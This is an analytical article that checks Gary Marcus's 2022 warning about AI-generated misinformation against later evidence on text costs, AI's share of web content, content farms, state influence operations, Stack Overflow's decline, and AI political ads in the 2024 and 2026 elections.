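# Gary Marcus's 2022 "Jurassic Park moment" warning about AI misinformation, checked against later evidence

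## What Gary Marcus predicted in December 2022

Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, warned in December 2022 that programs such as ChatGPT would almost certainly bury society in misinformation. Misinformation here means false or misleading content, whether or not the person spreading it intends to deceive. Marcus is a professor emeritus at New York University and has founded several AI companies. The introduction to Global Player's podcast *A Skeptical Take on the A.I. Revolution* describes him as one of the leading sceptics of AI, who worries about the direction of the research but does not oppose the technology itself.

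Marcus's warning was about large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on one, on November 30, 2022. Language Log's *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?* noted that by December 6, one newspaper was suggesting ChatGPT could eliminate Google within two years, and The Atlantic had declared the college essay dead.

Marcus replied to the excitement in *AI's Jurassic Park moment*, a post on his Substack newsletter. The blog of Communications of the ACM, a professional computing society's magazine, carried the same text. The magazine later printed it as *Hoping for the Best as AI Evolves* (2022) and dated the blog post to December 12, twelve days after ChatGPT's release. Scientific American published an adapted version as *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*. The original title refers to a line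 in the film Jurassic Park about scientists so absorbed in whether they could do something that they never asked whether they should.

### The argument

Marcus started from three premises: language models are unreliable, anyone can automate them to produce misinformation at unprecedented scale, and they cost almost nothing to run.

Language models are unreliable in that they hallucinate, or present false statements as fact. Marcus gave the example of a model that is asked why crushed porcelain is good in breast milk and may answer that it helps balance the milk's nutritional content. He explained in Scientific American that such systems model how people use words, not how the world works. They are often right because language often mirrors the world, but their accuracy is partly a matter of chance.

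On scale, the same version describes a test by Shawn Oakley, an independent researcher, who asked ChatGPT to write about vaccines "in the style of disinformation" (misinformation made or spread to deceive). The output cited a nonexistent study in the Journal of the American Medical Association that had supposedly found the COVID-19 vaccine effective in about 2 out of 100 people. Marcus linked this to the models' lack of any mechanism for checking truth, but the connection is weaker than he suggested. Oakley asked for a falsehood, and a model that never hallucinated could still write one on request. More accurate models would therefore help honest users without stopping propagandists.

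Marcus compared the cost of troll farms with that of language models. Russian troll farms, offices of paid workers posting under false identities, spent more than $1 million a month in the 2016 US election. By late 2022, a custom-trained language model cost less than $500,000, "for keeps". The comparison is uneven because a troll farm's monthly budget covers running accounts and building audiences as well as writing, while the $500,000 buys only a model that generates text.

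Marcus cited two early cases as signs that the trouble had begun. In mid-November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientific text, and withdrew it three days later after reports that it could produce political and scientific misinformation. Marcus thought the withdrawal came too late, since Meta had initially made the model open-source and published a paper describing how it was built. In the week of his post, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT because too few of them were correct. Marcus called this the "first front" of the wave of misinformation. Most of the people posting those answers were not malicious, however, so the case illustrates careless use and gives little evidence about propaganda.

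Marcus relied on a 2016 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, to extend his warning from careless use to propaganda. The report described what it called Russia's "firehose of falsehood", a campaign that puts out so many claims, consistent or not, that people become unsure what to believe. Marcus wrote that hallucinations are "not an obstacle, but a virtue" for such a campaign. Fortune (2023) summarised the aim that RAND described as sowing confusion and destroying trust, so that people rely on their social connections over experts. If the firehose theory is right, a campaign can succeed without persuading anyone of a particular lie, so an experiment showing that AI-written lies persuade few people would not refute the theory.

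Marcus proposed four remedies and called all of them urgent:

- Social media companies and search engines should extend Stack Overflow's ban to misleading machine-made content, and remove users who post it regularly. (The Scientific American version asks them to remove and label the content instead.)
- Countries should reconsider their policies on misinformation and might in time have to treat it as they treat libel, where someone produces it with enough malice and in enough volume.
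- Platforms should validate accounts more strictly, and systems that let people prove anonymously that they are not bots should become mandatory.
- Researchers should build a new kind of AI that joins language models to databases and formal reasoning, because language models are good at generating misinformation and poor at fighting it.

Two of these, the bans and the account checks, target the distribution of misinformation, which is a little odd because Marcus's argument is based on the cost of producing it. His critics would soon place the real bottleneck at roughly the same point, in distribution.

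### Six claims that evidence can check

The article is an opinion piece, and its forecasts are scattered through the text. Pulled out and put in order, with Marcus's own words for how sure he was, they come to six:

1. **The cost of making disinformation falls towards zero.** Marcus stated this without a hedge: the models are "on a path" to it, and "soon the price will drop further".
2. **A "tidal wave" of misinformation overruns society.** He called this "almost certain".
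3. **States and other propagandists use language models to attack social media and build fake websites in record volume.** He called this "likely".
4. **Scam artists build whole rings of fake sites, some with dubious medical advice, to sell advertising.** They "can" do so, he wrote, and are "presumably taking note". His one example, a set of sites falsely claiming that the actress Mayim Bialik sold CBD gummies, only "may" have involved such a model.
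5. **Stack Overflow dies.** This was conditional. It would happen if worthless answers flooded the site, and Marcus put no probability on the flood.
6. **The public can no longer know what to trust.** Propagandists want this, and with the new tools they "might succeed".

Marcus's claims concern different stages of misinformation, which are supply (how much false content people make), exposure (how much of it other people see) and effect (how far it changes beliefs or behaviour). The claims about falling costs, fake websites and scam sites concern supply. Many such scam sites are now called AI content farms, which are websites that publish large amounts of AI-written text with little or no human editing, usually to earn advertising money. Only the claim about loss of trust is clearly about effect. The "tidal wave" could mean supply or exposure, since a society "overrun" by misinformation presumably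 sees it.

Marcus was nearly certain about the wave but said only "might" about its consequence. Yet he opened by calling these systems "a real and imminent threat to the fabric of society", and said that this was no exaggeration. That claim is true only if the consequence follows, because even a great deal of false text threatens very little if nobody reads it or it doesn't change its readers.

He also gave no date for any of this and no way to measure it. "A volume we have never seen before" implies a baseline, but he did not give one. He did not forecast anything about an election either. He mentioned elections in the cost comparison with 2016, and once more in Scientific American, where he suggested that a legal limit on mass-produced falsehoods could apply to troll farms trying to sway a vote.

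### Elections enter in 2023

Marcus's election warnings came the following spring, in The Atlantic in March 2023 and in an early April interview published as Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says* (2023). He had just signed an open letter calling for a pause in the development of more powerful AI. He said his most immediate concern was that the 2024 election would be "a train wreck". He expected fake news stories that looked as if they came from authentic publications, in many variations, so good that nobody could tell the difference. He also worried about fake videos and stills, now usually called deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video showing a person saying or doing something they did not. In the same interview he granted that misinformation "may have already risen, but we don't really know". That fairly describes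 the measurement problem and is more cautious than anything in the December article.

On May 16, 2023, Marcus testified at a US Senate subcommittee hearing, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023). According to Fox News' *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing* (2023), he told the senators that language models "can and will create persuasive lies at a scale humanity has never seen before". He also said that outsiders would use them to affect elections and that "Democracy itself is threatened."

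These forecasts differ from the one in December. The "train wreck" forecast has a date but still no way to measure whether it came true. The testimony omits the "might" and adds a claim about persuasion, whereas the firehose argument relied only on the volume of misinformation and the confusion it causes. Judging the 2022 article by the 2024 election therefore tests a prediction that Marcus had not yet made when he wrote it.

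### The rival forecast

Some specialists doubted the warning from the start. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Fortune that recent presidential elections had already involved so much human-written misinformation that language models might make no noticeable difference.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave reasons for that doubt in *The LLaMA is out of the bag* (2023), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Someone had just leaked LLaMA, a capable language model that Meta had meant only for approved researchers, and many experts expected an explosion of misuse. But slightly weaker models had been freely available for years, and in that time Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no documented case of malicious use, apart from one research study. They did not think such cases had gone unreported, because the press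 had covered plenty of misuse without malice, such as students cheating, a science fiction magazine being swamped with machine-written submissions, and the news site CNET publishing investment advice full of errors.

Their explanation, shared with the philosopher Seth Lazar, was that the cost of producing lies does not limit influence operations, which are organised, concealed efforts, often by states, to sway opinion. They compared it to spam, where writing the email costs almost nothing and the hard part is finding the few people who will fall for it. In a later post, *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that generative AI gives bad actors "a cost reduction, not new capabilities".

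Narayanan and Kapoor named Marcus as someone likely to have good counterarguments. They also proposed a test: if there were still no reports of malicious use some months after the leak, people should rethink the risk. They deserve credit for proposing one, but it covers only whether propagandists use the models. Documented use would count against their reading of the record, but it would not refute their main point, which is about what limits an influence operation.

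Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made the fuller case in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review that cites Marcus among those worried about quantity. They argued that more supply spreads more misinformation only if supply was short before or some demand was unmet. (Demand for misinformation is people's wish for content that fits what they already believe, whatever its source.) They found that neither condition held. Misinformation was already abundant and free, yet the average internet user consumed very little of it, and a small, very active group consumed most. Members of that group stood out for their strong partisanship or low trust in institutions, but had no special access to false content. Conspiracy theories are about equally easy to find everywhere, but they are more popular in more corrupt countries. Attention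 is also finite, so producing more false articles does not give people more time to read them.

In response to the worry about quality, they argued that people see so much more reliable content than misinformation that AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance. Suppose a person reads 100 reliable articles for every false one. If AI leads that person to read 1% more reliable articles, that is one extra article, and they would have to read twice as many false articles to match the increase.

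They were equally sceptical of the warning about trust. They considered the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake once fakes are known to be common. They acknowledged some limited evidence that the tactic works, but said it did not depend on AI. Donald Trump had questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" recording years earlier, and whether such a denial works depends more on partisanship and prior trust in the speaker than on AI.

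The case has gaps, most of which its proponents acknowledged. Their evidence came mainly from rich democracies with competitive media, and they could not rule out worse effects elsewhere. They set aside falsehoods that well-intentioned users generate by accident because they saw no clear way for those to become a serious risk to society. As a result, they barely addressed Marcus's premise about unreliability or his Stack Overflow example. They also left out chatbots that befriend people and then feed them misinformation, which they considered speculative. Narayanan and Kapoor had judged personalised conversation to be probably the biggest threat from language models, bigger than cheaply produced text.

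Both sides accepted that false text was cheap to produce and would get cheaper, but they disagreed about whether that mattered. Settling that question requires evidence of how many people saw the false text and how it affected them, which even a large count of fake websites can't provide.

### Scoring a vague forecast

*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026) is one large-scale attempt to grade Marcus. It extracted 2,218 claims from the 474 posts he had published on Substack since May 2022 and used AI models to score them against the evidence as of March 2, 2026. It found that Marcus had been more right than wrong where the evidence could settle a claim, and that he did best when he was specific and technical.

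The method deserves less confidence than the number of claims suggests. In a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, copied at frontpage, davegoldblatt said that Claude had scored all 2,218 claims on its own judgment, without recording sources or reasons for each verdict. ChatGPT had cross-checked 164 themes against AI companies' own documentation. No human verified the verdicts. davegoldblatt conceded that language models were grading claims about language models, and agreed that the result was closer to "a structured first draft than a final verdict".

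The total would be hard to interpret even with careful grading, because trivial claims can raise the average. One commenter found that the claims marked as supported included the remark that a cat holding a remote control should not have a human hand. The breakdowns that davegoldblatt quoted are more useful. In them, 57% of 120 claims about hallucination were marked as supported, and 41% of 63 claims about a financial bubble in AI were marked as contradicted. Neither figure shows whether misinformation flooded society or changed what people believe.

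Another commenter suggested linking claims into chains and marking down a true claim if its author had used it to support a false one. This suits the December 2022 article better than averaging does. Marcus could be right about three of the six claims (cost, fake websites and scam sites), and a simple tally would count all three in his favor even if the loss of trust, which makes the warning serious, remained unproven.

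## Whether AI-made falsehoods became cheap and plentiful

Marcus's claim about cost is the simplest to check. AI companies charge for text by the token, a chunk that averages about three quarters of an English word, so a 500-word article takes roughly 670 tokens. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it charged $10 per million tokens of output. At that price, an article costs about two thirds of a cent, and the $1 million that Marcus said Russian troll farms spent in a month would buy about 150 million articles. Even at ten times that price, it would buy 15 million. The marketing agency Graphite, in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, describes companies spending hundreds of dollars on human-written content. At $200 an article, $1 million would buy 5,000 articles.

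Marcus was therefore right about the price of text. But the calculation leaves out the cost of accounts and audiences, which a troll farm's budget also covers, and the cost of replacing accounts that platforms remove. A propagandist with 150 million articles a month would need places to publish five million a day. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said in May 2024 that AI helped propagandists write more and translate better, but that they would struggle without a credible way to put the content in front of people (Michigan Public, 2024).

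### How much of the web AI writes

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) made the most careful estimate of the volume of AI text online in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of regular web scans, covering every scan from January 2019 to August 2026. In the last scan, about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

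Such figures depend on detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. Visokay and colleagues used two. Open Pangram is a small language model trained on labelled examples to recognize patterns typical of AI writing. Binoculars, which needs no labelled examples, measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, because machine-written text tends to be more predictable than human text.

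Detectors can flag human text as AI (a false positive) or miss AI text (a false negative). Graphite estimated one commercial detector's false positive rate by running it on 15,894 articles from before ChatGPT's release, nearly all of which humans must have written. The detector flagged 4.2% of them. Where AI text is rare, even a rate this low can make a large share of the flags wrong. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 58 in every 1,000 pages on .gov sites contain AI text. A detector that caught all 58 but had a 4.2% false positive rate would also flag about 40 human-written pages, so roughly two in five of its flags would be wrong.

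False negatives are harder to measure because a detector that catches one model's writing may miss another's. Graphite found that the same commercial detector missed only 0.6% of AI articles, but it tested only articles by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Binoculars caught just 15% of AI texts in a test on languages other than English, so Visokay and colleagues used it only on pages with English text. They corrected their totals for both kinds of error. They used pages from before 2022 to estimate how often the detectors flag human writing, and labelled texts to estimate how often the detectors miss AI writing.

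That correction works for large collections of texts but can't make a verdict on a single text reliable. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI.

Other researchers found very different shares, partly because they counted different things. Pew Research Center, in *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026), ran 490,000 English pages through Open Pangram. Graphite's newer study sampled 55,400 English articles and listicles, ran three detectors on them, and counted an article only if AI had written or helped write most of it, according to Axios's *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). *Future of AI Models* (Satharasi and Iyengar, 2025) reports that the marketing software company Ahrefs counted any new page containing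 some AI text. Pew's headline figures below come from Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*.

| Source | Pages counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, any language, August 2026 | about 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Search Engine Journal, on Pew | English pages of any age, July 2026 | about 10% |
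| Search Engine Journal, on Pew | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Axios, on Graphite | New English articles, mostly AI | about 50% |
| Satharasi and Iyengar, on Ahrefs | New pages with any AI text, 2025 | 74.2% |

The age of the pages explains some of the spread, since much of the text on the web dates from before 2022. Pew Research Center's 35% figure is also uncertain, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and Pew warned that those pages are not a random sample of the web.

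The gap between Pew's 10% and the 32.8% for English-only pages is more troubling, because both teams used Common Crawl and Open Pangram. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with very little text and corrected for detector errors, while Pew, they say, reported only the share that the detector flagged. Those choices probably account for much of the difference, but a threefold gap is still a good reason to treat any single figure as rough.

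Graphite found that AI's share of new articles reached 48% within two years of ChatGPT's release and then stayed near half from early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that, over the same period, AI's share of all pages rose faster than before. A steady share of new articles can still raise the share of all pages if new pages contain more AI text than old ones, but it doesn't explain why the rise sped up. The extra growth may have come from pages other than articles, such as those of shops and small businesses, or from owners rewriting old pages.

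All these studies measure who or what wrote the text, not whether it is true. They would count a dog walker's harmless business description written by ChatGPT, but not a hoax written by a person. Visokay and colleagues' results suggest that much of the growth is harmless. They ranked websites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. Nearly four fifths of the increase came from the two lowest-ranked groups, which consist of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The study's examples include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a French roofing contractor. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the lowest group, compared with 11.6% in the highest, which includes sites such as the Internet Archive and the Financial Times.

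Search engines may also keep much of this text from readers. In a separate study, Graphite found that AI-written articles mostly do not appear in Google and ChatGPT results. It did not measure how many people read them but suspected that few did. GPTZero shares that suspicion in *How Much of the Web is Being Written by AI?*, but it is not an independent check because it sells one of the detectors that Graphite used.

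### Content farms and scam sites

Counts of AI content farms come closer to what Marcus had in mind. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found 49 such farms in its first count, which The Verge reported in May 2023 in *AI is being used to generate whole spam sites*. MediaPost's *NewsGuard To Track AI-Generated Misinformation* later reported 150, and The Decoder's *NewsGuard identifies nearly 1,000 unreliable AI bot websites in 16 languages* then reported 966. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, gives a count of 3,006 as of March 17, 2026, about 61 times the first count in less than three years.

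Some of that growth probably reflects better searching. NewsGuard first looked for news sites that AI produced mostly or entirely, with little or no human oversight. In March 2026 it announced an automated system it had built with the detection company Pangram Labs (NewsGuard, 2026). The software flags sites with a significant amount of AI text, and human analysts remove the false positives, according to The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information*.

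The Decoder reported that the count had doubled within a year, which means about 1,500 new sites, or 125 a month. It also reported that the count was now growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Either people suddenly started building farms several times faster, or NewsGuard started finding them faster. The new software makes faster detection at least plausible.

Even so, the counts bear out Marcus's claim about sites that exist to sell advertising, which was only that scam artists could build them. Many of these content farms earn money from programmatic advertising, in which software places adverts automatically, so well-known brands often fund them unknowingly. General fraud statistics would be a poor test of this claim, because a content farm can take an advertiser's money without defrauding any reader.

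The medical part of Marcus's claim has less support. The total of 3,006 sites does not show how many give dubious health advice, or how many belong to the connected rings he described. NewsGuard describes the farms' output as "often inaccurate", but that does not show how many false stories they publish.

### AI's share of known falsehoods

Researchers need to know what share of false claims involves AI to judge whether it has flooded society with misinformation. Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms during that year's major elections. Meta has an interest in reporting a low number, and the figure is weak evidence about 2026 because image and video generators have improved a great deal since then.

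Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs studied 91,452 misleading posts on X for their 2025 paper, *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*. They used Community Notes, in which users write corrections to misleading posts and other users rate them. The AI-made posts were more often entertaining and tended to come from smaller accounts. They were more likely to go viral than other misleading posts, but slightly less believable and less harmful. This complicates the view that cheap fakes go unseen, because small accounts were reaching large audiences with them.

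Both measures will miss a good deal of the AI-written text that Marcus warned about, particularly text that hardly anyone read. Fact-checkers can often recognise an AI-made picture, but a false paragraph from a language model looks much like one from a person. Fact-checkers also tend to choose claims that have already spread.

### What states did with language models

Marcus thought it likely that states would use language models for propaganda, and they did. One of the clearest cases is DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. *Generative propaganda*, a 2025 paper in PNAS Nexus by Morgan Wack and colleagues at Clemson University, compared the site's articles from before and after it adopted a language model in 2023. After the change, the site published more articles and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted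 articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

This is good evidence that a propagandist can increase output without losing quality. The evidence that AI alone caused the increase is weaker, because a before-and-after comparison of one site can't rule out other changes, such as a larger budget or new instructions from its backers.

OpenAI's reports cover many more operations. The company rates each one from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far content spreads beyond the operation's own accounts. Two earlier Iranian operations barely spread. In one, typical posts on X got 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. In the other, an X account had 157 followers in January 2025 and followed 895 accounts, according to a separate OpenAI case report.

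On October 8, 2026, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about an Iranian and a Russian operation that did better. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and write pitches to editors. They placed almost 100 articles in small and medium-sized outlets, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The Middle East Monitor, a British site, ran at least 21 of them.

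The operators certainly lied about who was writing, but the false bylines don't make every article false. The Jerusalem Post, in *OpenAI*, traced one article to the website International Policy Digest, which ran it under the headline "The Knesset Revolt Netanyahu Couldn't Prevent". It portrayed Israeli politics as insecure, which an article can do without making any false statements.

The reach of the articles is also uncertain. One outlet that ran them had nearly two million followers on Facebook and about 355,000 on X, but far fewer people may have read them. OpenAI rated the article campaign 4 out of 6. The same operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which drew little engagement and received a rating of 2, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

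These results fit poorly with Marcus's picture of automatic weapons firing at record volume. The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, an average of six or seven a month, which a small office could have written by hand. The operators got their best results by winning over editors one at a time and their worst from mass-produced comments.

The Russian operation relied even less on volume. Its operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and AI-made fakes were a minority of the work. Their greatest success came from an email in which they posed as an education authority in Lima, Peru, and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Many Poles revile Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist, because his movement killed Poles during the Second World War. NPR found that a Peruvian outlet had reported one such event. A Polish news story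 about it then prompted a member of the European Parliament to suggest barring Bandera's supporters from entering the country. OpenAI rated the operation 5, the highest rating it had given, but warned that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

OpenAI concluded that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. Darren Linvill, who co-wrote the DCWeekly study, saw a larger benefit in the Iranian case. He told NPR that AI had given the operators English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which would have been much harder for a similar operation a few years earlier. His point counts against Kapoor and Narayanan's view that AI offers propagandists only lower costs. It only partly supports Marcus, because Linvill describes a gain in fluency and Marcus's argument rested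 on quantity.

OpenAI exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, but it can find only those that use its own products. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, with no account for a company to ban. In August 2026 OpenAI described a Russian front called the International Burke Institute that promoted itself with comments written by ChatGPT. The articles on its website did not come from OpenAI's models, and many were copies of real academic work. The known cases show that states use language models for propaganda, but the amount they produce this way could be much larger than reported.

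### Stack Overflow

Marcus's forecast about Stack Overflow was narrower and easier to check. He expected the site to fail if bad answers flooded it and drove programmers away. Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT answers to try to prevent this.

At the site's height in the mid-2010s, users posted around 200,000 questions a month. By December 2025 they were posting only a few thousand. The decline had started well before ChatGPT, which leaves open what language models added to it and how.

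Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs measured ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (PNAS Nexus, 2024). They compared the site with similar ones in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where the early chatbot was less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to those sites.

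If bad answers had been driving people away, the quality of posts should have dropped. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change in the votes that posts received, and activity fell by similar amounts among experienced and inexperienced users. This fits the simpler explanation that programmers started asking ChatGPT instead of the site. Marcus foresaw that ChatGPT would endanger Stack Overflow, but he expected its answers to be too poor to use, and programmers evidently found them good enough to switch. But the ban was in force for nearly all of those six months, so we can't tell from the study what would have happened without it.

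## Whether AI-made falsehoods changed elections

To show that fakes affected an election, researchers have to compare people who saw a fake with similar people who didn't, ideally after assigning them to the two groups at random. Counting fakes, or the people who saw them, isn't enough. Even a proven change of opinion affects an election only if it changes enough votes to matter. Most of the evidence on AI and elections concerns the supply of fakes, with very little on whether they changed votes.

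### The 2024 elections

Kapoor and Narayanan checked their own forecast in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. The 78 cases came from WIRED magazine's tracker of AI use in elections worldwide in 2024. For each case, they judged whether its maker meant to deceive and estimated what similar content would have cost without AI. They counted a fake clip of a candidate saying something they never said as deceptive, but not parody, an openly translated speech or a chatbot's wrong answer to a voter's question.

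They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. Many of these were ordinary campaigning. One Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, used a clone of his own voice to read out messages he had typed. For each of the other 39, they estimated that a photo editor, video editor or voice actor could have made similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most.

The first finding, that half the cases had no deceptive intent, leaves room for misinformation in those cases, because a chatbot can give a voter false information without anyone meaning to deceive them. Marcus's premise about unreliable models covers that kind of error. The cost estimate is also incomplete because it covers only a single fake. Marcus was worried about volume, and at $300 each, a thousand fakes made by hand would cost $300,000.

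The sample is a bigger problem, because WIRED could only list cases that somebody had recognised as AI, so a fake that fooled everyone would be missing. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that the small total could mean either that deepfakes were rare or that the tracker had missed many of them. They pointed to a similar list by the German Marshall Fund, which had 133 entries, but a second list of known cases probably misses many of the same fakes.

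Comparing AI-made fakes with other kinds is more informative than counting them. The News Literacy Project, which documented misinformation about the 2024 US election, found seven times as many "cheap fakes" as AI-made items. Cheap fakes are misleading media made with ordinary editing or staging. In one example from India, someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes outnumbered deepfakes by more than 20 to one. Fact-checkers surely missed some AI content, but they would have had to miss most of it for AI-made fakes to have been as common as cheap fakes.

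Tuquero (2024), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, similarly concluded after the US vote that the expected avalanche of AI misinformation had not arrived. Falsehoods about voting machines and mail-in ballots spread widely, mostly through text posts and old or edited footage. Donald Trump and JD Vance falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants were eating pets in Springfield, Ohio, and the claim already had a huge audience when AI images on that theme spread across the internet.

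The best-known case supporting Marcus's warning is a robocall in New Hampshire in January 2024, in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged people not to vote in the state's primary. A street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1, according to Tuquero. Kapoor and Narayanan objected that an impersonator could have recorded the same message, which is true, but an impersonator would probably have cost more. Nobody has shown how many people stayed home because of the call.

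The Brennan Center's *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections* describes cases with larger audiences. Elon Musk shared a fake video of Kamala Harris on X, and deepfakes of Indian celebrities criticising Prime Minister Narendra Modi went viral. These cases show that many people saw the fakes, although Musk's following probably explains the reach of the Harris video better than AI does. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, takes the threat seriously but reported no direct, measurable impact on any election's outcome. Few people ran studies that could have detected an impact, so this is weaker than a finding that there was none.

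A better reason to expect small effects is that campaigns rarely persuade anyone, as Simon and Altay argued in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025). They cited political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's analysis of 40 field experiments, whose best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had no effect, on average, on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. Nine new experiments on personal contact also found an average effect of zero. In another experiment, researchers removed political ads from Facebook and Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election and detected no change in turnout or in people's opinions of the candidates. Most voters are already loyal to a party and interpret new information in light of that loyalty.

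Simon and Altay had predicted much of this in 2023, so they were also assessing their own forecast. Their evidence is strong, but the estimated effect of zero is an average for general elections. Party loyalty guides voters much less in a primary, where the candidates belong to the same party. The experiments also tested ordinary campaigning, and a realistic video of an opponent saying something outrageous might have a different effect.

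### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns made many such videos for the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, had detected less than $50,000 of spending on AI ads in the 2024 campaigns. In its first count for the new cycle, it found 33 ads and $19.7 million in spending (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026). By its second count, in September, spending was at least $80 million (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). The October count was $137 million (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026), and the last total was $187 million (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

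| Source | Date in 2026 | AI ads | Spending | Republican share of ads | Ads with no AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wesleyan Media Project | May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 52% |
| Wesleyan Media Project | September 4 | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 69% |
| Rogelberg | October 11 | 220 | $137 million | 81% | more than 70% |
| Deck | after the vote | not given | $187 million | 90% | not given |

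The researchers looked for ads that news reports had described as AI-made or that carried an AI disclaimer, and their staff watched for AI visuals. They used estimates of the spending on each ad from AdImpact, an ad-tracking company. The totals are minimums, because no federal rule requires a disclaimer and subtle uses of AI are hard to spot.

Better searching also explains some of the growth. In May the project's staff had only just started checking ads themselves, so the early search relied more on disclaimers, which probably made disclosure look more common than it was. But the rise from $50,000 to $187 million is probably too large for a change in method to explain fully.

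AI ads were still a small part of the campaign. The $19.7 million in May was about 1% of the nearly $2 billion that Wesleyan Media Project researchers counted in races for Congress and governor. The project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* put political ad spending at almost $3 billion by August 9. September's $80 million was a little under 3% of that, but the true share of known AI ads was lower because total spending kept growing after August 9.

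Not all of this money went to falsehoods. Rogelberg noted that a campaign might use AI to replace stock footage of a handshake. By contrast, Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, ran an ad with an AI-made version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico. It showed Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech about God and gender that he never gave. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) describes an ad in which Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughs at cards reading "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11."

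Most of these ads were run by candidates and political groups that the researchers could identify, not by the covert propagandists and scam artists Marcus warned about in 2022. The sponsors disclosed that they had paid for the ads, but most did not disclose that they had used AI. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blamed this lack of disclosure on a patchwork of state laws.

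The ads also complicate the argument of Marcus's critics, who said that distribution is the hard part of spreading lies. It is hard for a troll farm, but a rich campaign can buy an audience, and the $187 million is mainly the cost of showing the ads. The critics were right that distribution is the main cost, but their comparison with spam doesn't fit a politician who can put an invented speech on television.

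### Whether the ads worked

Talarico, who was among the most deepfaked candidates in the country, won in Texas. His win seems to support one verdict after the vote, that the ads had not swayed voters, but we can't know how he would have done without them. They might have narrowed his margin or even helped him. According to Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*, Talarico made the ads a campaign theme. In one spot he walked through a warehouse of televisions showing the attacks and denied them one by one. Another spot carried the line "Made by humans, not AI."

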